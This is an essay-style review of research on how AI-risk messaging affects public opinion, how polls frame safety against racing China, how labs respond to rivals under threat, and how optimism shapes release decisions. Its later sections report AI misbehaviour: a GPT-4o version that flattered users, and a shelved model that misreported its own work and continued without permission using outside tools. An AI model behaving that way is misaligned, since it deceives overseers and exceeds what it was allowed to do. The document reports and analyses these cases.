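Critics of catastrophic warnings often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded in advance. Two experiments included only Americans, and the third included equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

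Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, depending on their group. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

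Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence was weaker when participants used a ten-point scale. There was no consistent sign that the headlines reduced concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The increase in the third experiment was 0.12, which could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

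The best evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where those headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Whatever they had read, participants there thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

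So warnings of catastrophe probably don't make people care less about present harms, at least right after they read a few headlines. Critics can still object that participants rated each risk separately, so they could become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. The experiments didn't test for this effect in newspapers or legislatures, where space and time are limited and a new concern may well displace an old one.

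Campaigners may also care more about whether people will act than about what they believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages fail.

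They suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. In Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, warnings that mentioned death had a positive effect when researchers measured it the same day (0.16). Warnings that didn't mention death did somewhat better (0.34), but the margins of error overlapped. Distance from everyday experience may be the bigger obstacle. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which all the stories about harm from AI increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims did so more than statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Superintelligence has no real victims yet for such stories to describe.

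### Fear of AI and support for military AI

A warning about AI can also be a warning about a rival. In 2018, the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to different messages about an AI arms race with China, and reported the results in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

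- A nationalist article said that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- A war-risk article said that the race could increase the danger of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then considered two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

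Only the war-risk article had a clear effect. The researchers report that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which is the change in the level of agreement, not the share of participants who changed their minds. People who read it also agreed more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. Fear of the technology's consequences can therefore weaken support for racing, but only one of the two articles that mentioned war had this effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking on this subject, or the appeal to humanity may have softened the warning.

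The nationalist article's failure doesn't show that the race frame is harmless. Every participant had already read that a race was under way, so the experiment could only measure what a further article added. Participants may also have been worried about China before they began. In the same survey, 45% of those who rated China's AI research called it above average, compared with 36% of those who rated America's.

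Most participants didn't see arming and cooperating as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was only −0.05. Someone who fears an arms race may still want their own side armed if one happens.

A much larger survey in January 2026 found something similar in other countries. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed its answers from 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants judged six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system had the least support in every country.

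Contrary to their prediction, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perceived benefits were the strongest predictor of support, followed by hawkish views about military force. The researchers suggest that some people may reason from strategic necessity, believing that if AI is dangerous, their own military had better have it. Europeans who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, which fits this explanation.

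That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the questions about risk covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity, but not foreign armies. People who take AI seriously may rate it as powerful in every respect, including its dangers and its military value. Part of the link could also arise because some people tend to choose high numbers on almost any agreement scale. A survey taken at one time can't settle which explanation is right, or show that frightening people about AI would increase their support for military AI.

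The result seems to conflict with the finding in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people who see AI as a risk prefer safety over innovation. But that survey used a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so respondents who thought AI was both very promising and very dangerous had to choose a point somewhere in the middle. Jungherr and colleagues measured benefits and risks separately. They also asked what respondents' armed forces should do, and it is much easier to imagine a rival when thinking about the military than when thinking about consumer products. People who fear AI can favour strict rules for companies and still accept a military build-up.

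### Safety against the lead over China

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules often argue that such rules would hand the lead to China. Whether American voters accept this argument depends a good deal on how pollsters ask about it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters about regulation. Two other surveys asked adults how important it is for the US to lead in AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports answers from 3,488 people, and *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports answers from 2,000.

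| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% chose standards, 8% no regulation |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is that the US leads in AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
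| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is that the US leads in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 |

These results are compatible because Pew and RAND asked about leadership without mentioning any trade-offs, so a respondent could value it highly and still give it up for something more important. In an earlier Change Research survey, in March 2025, a majority of voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress, but a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found a similar combination among 2,000 American adults. Respondents rated US dominance in AI as very important, but they preferred that multinational and public-private partnerships, rather than the US government, oversee powerful AI.

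RAND described the public's answer as "a resounding yes", while Pew's 43% sounds lukewarm. Much of the gap comes from which answers each organisation counted. RAND's 72% includes everyone above the midpoint of the scale. If Pew had included people who called American leadership somewhat important, its figure would have been 77%. Officials can therefore quote whichever figure suits their argument about public support for a race.

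Wording can also change what a respondent is choosing between. The AI Policy Institute asked about banning a local data centre, and 57% supported the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% supported the identically worded ban when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The institute's standards option also mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, whereas the no-regulation option left all responsibility to users. Few people would turn down protection from bioweapons when the question mentions no drawback. The 78% to 8% result is therefore weak evidence of how voters would weigh safety against losing to China.

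Still, the institute worded its questions about federal oversight in eight ways, and support never fell below 59%. The direction of opinion therefore seems more reliable than any particular percentage. However, all eight wordings came from the same organisation, and the respondents came from opt-in online panels, according to the full *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by traits such as age, education and past vote, but weighting can't correct for every difference between volunteers and other voters.

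Sponsors influence polls partly by deciding what to ask. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI. Guardrails and copyright protection each had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. A defence contractor would probably have chosen different priorities to compare.

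A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. Before the Institute for Family Studies ran the poll described in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, it had publicly warned against stopping states from regulating AI. The institute tried to word every question neutrally, and found strong support for regulation. Several respondents still complained that the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry.

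### Why officials may not follow the polls

Public opinion puts pressure on officials only if voters care enough to act on it. A voter may tell a pollster that safety matters more than beating China, for example, and then choose a candidate because of the cost of living. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. They cite political science research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine what happens.

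Politicians sometimes pursue AI policies that have little support in polls. Only 16% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet federal politicians have repeatedly proposed doing so. They may believe that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies, be responding to industry lobbying, or doubt that many people will vote based on the issue.

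Public pressure could become stronger. The Institute for Family Studies reports that Americans are willing to vote against candidates over their positions on AI, though people can say this without weighing AI against everything else on a ballot. Trippenbach and colleagues cite civil rights, climate change and gun rights as issues that campaigns brought to public attention and helped put on the political agenda. That is partly why they recommend talking about jobs and children, which people already care about.

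Officials also differ from survey respondents in what they know and whom they answer to. An official who has read classified assessments of China's progress may be unmoved by a headline that alarms a voter, or may be far more frightened than the voter. To find out whether a message sways officials, researchers need to test it on officials, as they have done with state legislators.

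## How organisations behave when a rival is seen as a threat

Executives usually learn about a rival from subordinates, who choose what to pass on, whereas people in an experiment read an alarming message directly and answer questions about it. Executives then respond by setting deadlines and budgets and reassigning staff. Fear can distort what subordinates and executives tell each other. This matters for AI safety because the people who approve a release are seldom the ones who ran the tests.

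### From threat to habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to threats in much the same way. A threat, as Amabile and Conti (1999) explain the term, is an event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. The response then unfolds in steps:

1. People take in less information, because they narrow their attention and use fewer channels.
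2. Control tightens, so that fewer people make the decisions and those people sit higher up.
3. The organisation falls back on whatever it has practised most.

When a threat is familiar, falling back on a practised response and leaving decisions to a small group can work well. The response is probably the right one, and the group can order it quickly. According to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, this rigidity is often harmful when the threat is large, new and unforeseen.

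Whether threat rigidity makes an organisation careful or reckless depends on its habits. A hospital that always double-checks prescriptions may cling to that habit in a crisis. An AI lab whose most practised routine is training and releasing bigger models will probably respond to a threat by doing that faster.

The theory is well known but not as well tested. Staw and his co-authors assembled it from earlier research, such as experiments on stress, and collected no new data. Later tests mostly inferred a threat from figures such as a company's return on assets, without asking anyone whether they felt threatened. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a literature review by DeBode and Mazzei (2025), still urges researchers to work out which threats produce rigid responses.

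Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson gave a different account in 1987, based on whether managers label an issue a threat or an opportunity. *Strategic Issues*, a review of this research, calls this the most widely used way of classifying such issues. A threat implies a likely loss and little control, while an opportunity implies a likely gain and more control. Dutton and Jackson predicted that managers who see a threat will make large changes inside their own organisation, while those who see an opportunity will involve more people and try to change the world outside. When ChatGPT appeared, for example, Google's managers could see it as a threat to their search business or as proof that people wanted a technology Google had helped to invent.

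Managers can't freely choose whether to label an issue a threat or an opportunity. *Discerning threats and opportunities* reports an experiment in which an issue's characteristics led managers to see it as one or the other. For example, a chief executive may not convince anyone that a collapse in sales is an opportunity.

In research on individuals, prospect theory predicts gambling, while fear seems to predict caution. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* helps reconcile the two by separating loss of control, which belongs to threat rigidity, from loss of resources, which belongs to prospect theory. Threats affected organisations' actions as earlier work predicted, but opportunities did not. A lab that fears a rival may therefore tighten its internal procedures and gamble in the market at the same time, and telling its managers to see the rival as an opportunity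 may not change much.

### How newspapers spent money on the internet

In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert studied how eight newspaper organisations responded to digital publishing. He distinguished between resource rigidity, which is the failure to move money into a new business, and routine rigidity, which is spending that money in the old way. He found that the same companies invested heavily and kept rigid habits.

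When newspapers saw the internet as a threat, their resource rigidity (reluctance to change what they invested in) fell, but their routine rigidity (reluctance to change how they worked) rose. Managers who feared losing readers and advertisers funded websites they had previously neglected. They also centralised authority, experimented less and relied on what the newspaper already had, so the websites tended to resemble the printed paper. Newspapers did better when they brought in outsiders and separated the online venture from the main business. The parent company could then keep funding the venture because it saw a threat, while the people running the venture saw an opportunity.

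A study of eight organisations in one industry can't establish how often this happens, and the newspapers that felt most threatened may also have had the most entrenched routines. But Gilbert's distinction is useful for judging AI companies, because it applies to fear of the technology as well as fear of a rival. A lab alarmed by its own models can spend much more on safety research without changing its release process.

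### What Nokia's managers told each other

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, and it soon gave up developing its own smartphone software. To find out why, Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014.

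Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and saw it as a threat. A manager who worked closely with the chief executive recalled him bringing up touch screens in every executive meeting. Another top manager said that learning the iPhone would run Apple's own operating system "made my hair stand on end".

Nokia's middle managers mostly feared their superiors and each other. Many had seen or heard about the chairman shouting at people, and one executive reportedly hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. At one site, the chairman told researchers and developers that 15% of them would be gone within a year if things didn't improve. Frequent reorganisations forced people to reapply for their own jobs. Few of these managers feared Apple. Some thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, a point a Nokia executive also made in public.

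These two fears fed each other:

1. Top managers demanded faster results without explaining how serious the competition was.
2. Middle managers promised too much, hid bad results from usability tests and, in at least one case, built a demonstration to fake progress.
3. Top managers, none of whom was a software engineer, came to believe that the software was in much better shape than it was.
4. They therefore asked for still more phones, and people moved from the operating system to individual devices. The software got worse, which made the bad news more dangerous to report.

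Threat-rigidity theory assumes that everyone in an organisation perceives the same threat, but at Nokia the leaders feared the competition and most of the people doing the work did not. The leaders partly caused this difference. One said he couldn't admit that Nokia's existing system was inferior because he feared that doing so would hurt sales and because he wanted staff to keep believing in it.

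Vuori and Huy took unusual care to check their account. They asked people at different levels about the same events, and they found books, notes and news reports from the time that described fear at Nokia. Twenty-one of the 23 informants who saw the finished model agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Of the 37 written replies, 34 supported the main findings, although people who found the account wrong or tiresome may not have replied.

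The main weakness of Huy and Vuori's Nokia study is hindsight. The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, when everyone had a reason to explain the failure and middle managers had a reason to blame their bosses. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Who killed Nokia*, Huy and Vuori reject the popular explanations that Nokia was complacent, technically inferior or blind to the iPhone. Their interviews support this only partly, since they describe software that was hard to work with and middle managers who were confident that Nokia's products were better. I think the study shows convincingly that fear distorted internal reporting, but not how much of Nokia's fall it caused.

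The second step matters most for an AI lab. A safety researcher who thinks a model needs another month of work may be in the same position as a Nokia manager with a failed usability test. Leaders who have made it clear that the launch date can't move may hear that the model is nearly ready, and sincerely believe it.

### Two code reds

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected the work of several groups. Google had also reassigned staff from its research division, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products.

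A second New York Times report, in January 2023, described Google's plans for more than 20 new products and a chatbot version of search. Google intended to use a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether a technology is fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It announced its chatbot, Bard, in February. The promotional material showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

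Bloomberg later reported that reviewers had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. If so, Google's leaders knew of the risks when they approved the launch, whereas at Nokia bad news had not reached senior leaders.

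Google's response partly fits the theory. Control became more centralised, as the company's founders returned for strategy meetings and, in April 2023, Google merged its two main AI labs. But Google had previously been reluctant to release chatbots, partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation, so it was not falling back on habit when it rushed one out. Prospect theory explains the rushed release better, because Google's managers now expected a loss if they waited.

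OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for ChatGPT. This looks much more like threat rigidity, because the company tightened control and returned to its most successful product.

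OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped bring in resources but wasn't the reason for the timing, since the model had been in development for months. This is plausible, because training a frontier model takes longer than two weeks. But a code red can still shorten the final stage, when testers decide whether a finished model is fit to release.

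The projects that OpenAI postponed were commercial, so the delay may have done little direct harm to safety work. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman also called in the memo for better use of "user signals", which include the one-click ratings people give to answers. This carried a less obvious risk, because OpenAI had relied heavily on such signals for an earlier version of its GPT-4o model, which flattered users so much that the company withdrew that version. The newspaper reported that Altman believed OpenAI had since dealt with the worst effects, an example of optimism about control.

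These two cases are fairly good evidence of motive, because the leaked memos were meant for staff and named the competitor's product as the problem. They are weaker evidence of who made the decisions and why. Pichai, for instance, later said that he had not issued a code red himself, though others at Google might have used the phrase. The cases are even weaker evidence of effects on safety, since outsiders can't know how long the reviews would have taken without the alarm.

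### Safety rules that depend on competitors

A code red is a temporary response to a rival. Some labs' safety policies also allow for responses to rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, for example, needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

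The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

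OpenAI's argument is about marginal risk, the danger that its own model adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a known biological weapon, an attacker can use that model instead. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model then protect fewer people but still hinder legitimate researchers.

This reasoning applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. Attackers can choose the least protected model, so one careless developer may undo much of the benefit of other developers' safeguards. A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not another company's model has escaped too, and a second one adds to the danger. OpenAI's framework covers safeguards against both risks, so a clause that makes sense for misuse could weaken protection against loss of control.

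Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause could lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose three labs have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 70 points, and a fourth releases a comparable model with safeguards worth 30. If the only rule were to remain more protective than the fourth lab, the others could drop to 31. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each lab could argue that its own reduction adds little risk, even if the reductions together add a lot.

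Much therefore depends on who makes the judgement. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leadership also feels the competitive pressure most directly. Leaders can misjudge even their own company's technology, as Nokia's did with the state of its software, and OpenAI's would have to assess a rival's safeguards from outside.

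The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the clause followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI gave a different reason for changing its testing, saying that it was releasing better models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up, along with occasional deeper checks.

Anthropic went further in its 2026 revision, whose main policy made its firm promises to delay depend on where competitors stand. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic had said it might make an exception and lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

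Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that a careful lab that stops alone gives up its influence to less careful ones. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks so that outsiders could judge its decisions. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Time that the revision suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

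Both companies have a point about unilateral restraint. But if rivals know that Anthropic will wait only when it is clearly ahead, or when the others are careful too, they have less reason to expect restraint in a close race. The policies might do more good if they reliably rewarded careful competitors, which Anthropic's promise to match its close competitors' precautions partly does.

### The model OpenAI held back

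In August 2026, OpenAI faced a test of how its framework worked under pressure, after finding that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI slowed the model's development, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the recent exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

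OpenAI's example shows that a company can worry about what others will build and still slow down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI had nonetheless put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold, without saying when it would resume.

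OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

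OpenAI held back a more capable model even though it was aiming for an October launch and had close rivals, which shows that competition does not always push a company to release. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. Releasing a model with known problems so soon afterwards would have been embarrassing.

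OpenAI also gave up less by shelving this model than it might seem. As Gangwar noted, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. Customers therefore had new products to use. The faults were commercial problems as well as safety problems, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected them to be more capable still, so it was still competing with its rivals.

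A lab would face a harder test if customers loved its model, only its safety team could see the danger, and a rival had just taken the lead. Outsiders may never learn how a lab handled such a case, because companies rarely announce that they overruled their testers and may not announce that they delayed a release for safety reasons. The public record therefore probably misses examples of both caution and haste.

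OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, and the company, whatever its leaders' motives, cancelled the launch when it was only days or weeks away. At Nokia, by contrast, people with comparable doubts often kept them to themselves.

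## How optimism leads developers to go ahead

Google's leaders launched Bard after reviewers had listed its risks. Leaders who have heard a warning may go ahead anyway because they expect things to turn out well. They may believe that the technology will work and do a lot of good, that they are skilled, particularly compared with their rivals, or that people can control the dangers.

In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Elon Musk and Greg Brockman an update that contains all three. Sutskever expected convincing chatbots within three years. He thought OpenAI, then a non-profit with 55 staff, had a real chance of shaping the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He also wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered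 to fool a model.

OpenAI's founders were roughly right about the technology and about themselves, but far too optimistic about control. The chatbots they expected arrived about two years late, and OpenAI became one of the leading labs. But adversarial examples kept fooling models for years. In January 2018 Brockman made a bolder prediction, telling Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. More than eight years later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for acting without permission.

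This pattern may be common because developers get much quicker feedback on the first two beliefs. Users notice within days if a model doesn't work, but a safeguard against a rare disaster can look good for years because nothing has tested it.

### Why too many people enter

People who are confident in their own skill often have a low opinion of everyone else's. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave odds that high to a similar business run by someone else.

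Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether this leads people into crowded markets in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, players chose at the same time, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, with more for those who ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out got nothing. The ranking was random in some rounds, and in others it depended on the players' scores on puzzles or trivia, which they would only learn later.

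With room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, because five losers at $10 each cancel out the $50 prize. Each further entrant costs the group another $10. Entrants as a group made money when chance decided the ranking, but more people entered and profits fell when skill decided it. Players who had volunteered after hearing that knowledge of the trivia would help them did worst, and on average those who entered lost money as a group in the skill rounds.

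The players forecast the number of entrants fairly well, and many expected the group to lose money while they themselves made some. Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to "reference group neglect", which Collins, in *Overconfidence*, explains as forgetting that the other players had also volunteered because they thought they were good. A trivia expert may be much better than the average person and still be mediocre in a room full of trivia experts. Founders of AI labs risk the same mistake, since their competitors also joined the field believing they were unusually talented or careful.

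But in a 2007 study that Collins describes, Moore and colleagues found that too many people entered a market when it looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked hard. Building frontier AI looks very hard, which should put people off, though founders who think more computing power will solve most of the problems may expect it to be easier. Grieco and Hogarth offer another explanation for why people enter, which is that they like uncertain bets on subjects they feel competent in, even if they don't overrate their ability. If so, showing founders an accurate ranking of their skill might not stop them.

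Too much entry in these experiments harms only the entrants, but an AI lab that overrates its ability to control a model could harm people who never chose to take the risk.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

If several developers could each release a dangerous technology, and one release is enough to do the damage, a single optimistic developer can cause it even if all the others are cautious. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but Austin reportedly said that a few "could do little harm".

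Their model makes the problem precise. Let a project's true value to the world be −1, so that nobody should go ahead. Each developer estimates this value with a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. One developer makes this mistake when the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of p = 0.159, or about 16%. If N developers make independent errors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

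P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%. For ten developers it is 82%. None of them is biased, and all of them want what is best for the world. On average, though, the most optimistic of five estimates the value at about +0.16, which is enough to go ahead.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and use similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. The table compares independent errors, errors with a correlation of 0.5 (half of their variance comes from a shared source) and identical errors.

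| Developers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Extra developers add less danger when their estimates are correlated, because ten developers with the same opinion are no more likely to go ahead than one. But correlation doesn't help if the shared opinion is too optimistic. If excitement about AI raised every estimate by 1 and the remaining errors were independent, a single developer would go ahead half the time, and at least one of five would go ahead 97% of the time.

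Developers could compensate by requiring a higher estimated value before going ahead when others can also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad projects are equally common and errors are as large as the typical differences between projects, each of four developers should go ahead only when its estimate of the project's value is above 1. For the project worth −1, this cuts the chance of a wrongful release from about 50% to 9%. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. But all the developers have to follow the rule, including the optimists, who will see the least need for it.

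*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that people who act alone usually do good. The model partly supports this view. If a project is valuable, having many developers makes it more likely that one will go ahead even if the rest are too cautious. A world with many independent inventors gets more good inventions and more bad ones, and it is better off overall if it can undo the bad ones. Most software mistakes can be undone, but the theft or escape of a model that can copy itself might not be.

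### What bold executives achieve

Overconfident people also start things that more realistic people wouldn't try. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2010), Galasso and Simcoe studied 627 chief executives at 290 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They couldn't ask the executives how confident they were, so they inferred their confidence from how they handled their own stock options. An executive who keeps options that would already pay a large profit is betting that the company's shares will rise further, even though much of the executive's wealth and career depends on the company.

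The arrival of a chief executive who was overconfident by this measure was associated with a 25 to 35% increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The increase was larger in more competitive industries and where the chief executive was also chairman and president. Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend before the new executive arrived, which suggests that boards weren't simply hiring bold executives once innovation was already picking up.

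Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident CEOs spent more on innovation and got more patents and citations for what they spent. Their share prices also swung more, but their sales and profitability were no lower. The gain in innovation appeared only in innovative industries, which would include AI.

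These are correlations, and measuring success by patents leaves out most of what could go wrong. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) lists costs that other researchers have found, including bad mergers and failed pioneering products. Shareholders bear most of those costs. None of these studies measures harm to people outside the company, which is the main worry about AI.

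Outside oversight may reduce the harms of boldness while preserving some of its benefits. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened oversight of American public companies, overconfident executives took less risk, and their companies performed better and became more valuable. Companies that had met the new requirements before the law passed did not change in this way, which makes it more likely that the oversight was responsible. But the overconfident executives also invested less, and Galasso and Simcoe had found the largest gains in innovation where executives had the most freedom. Stricter oversight of AI labs could therefore make them better run but somewhat less inventive.

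### What delay costs

Optimists also argue that caution about AI leads to deaths. In October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen made this case bluntly in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces the passage, which names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could address. Andreessen concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder".

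The first half of this makes a reasonable point about benefits, since people do die when drugs arrive a year late. The second half adds an accusation of murder. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* notes that Andreessen borrows the language of a movement that sees a battle between good accelerationists and evil "decels". By the same reasoning, someone who rushed out an AI that killed people would be at least as responsible for those deaths as someone who delayed an AI that would have saved lives.

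In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is at least as optimistic about what AI could do and explains more of his reasoning. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, so Amodei thinks more intelligence would speed them up at least tenfold. Because experiments still take time, he doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, but he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of powerful AI.

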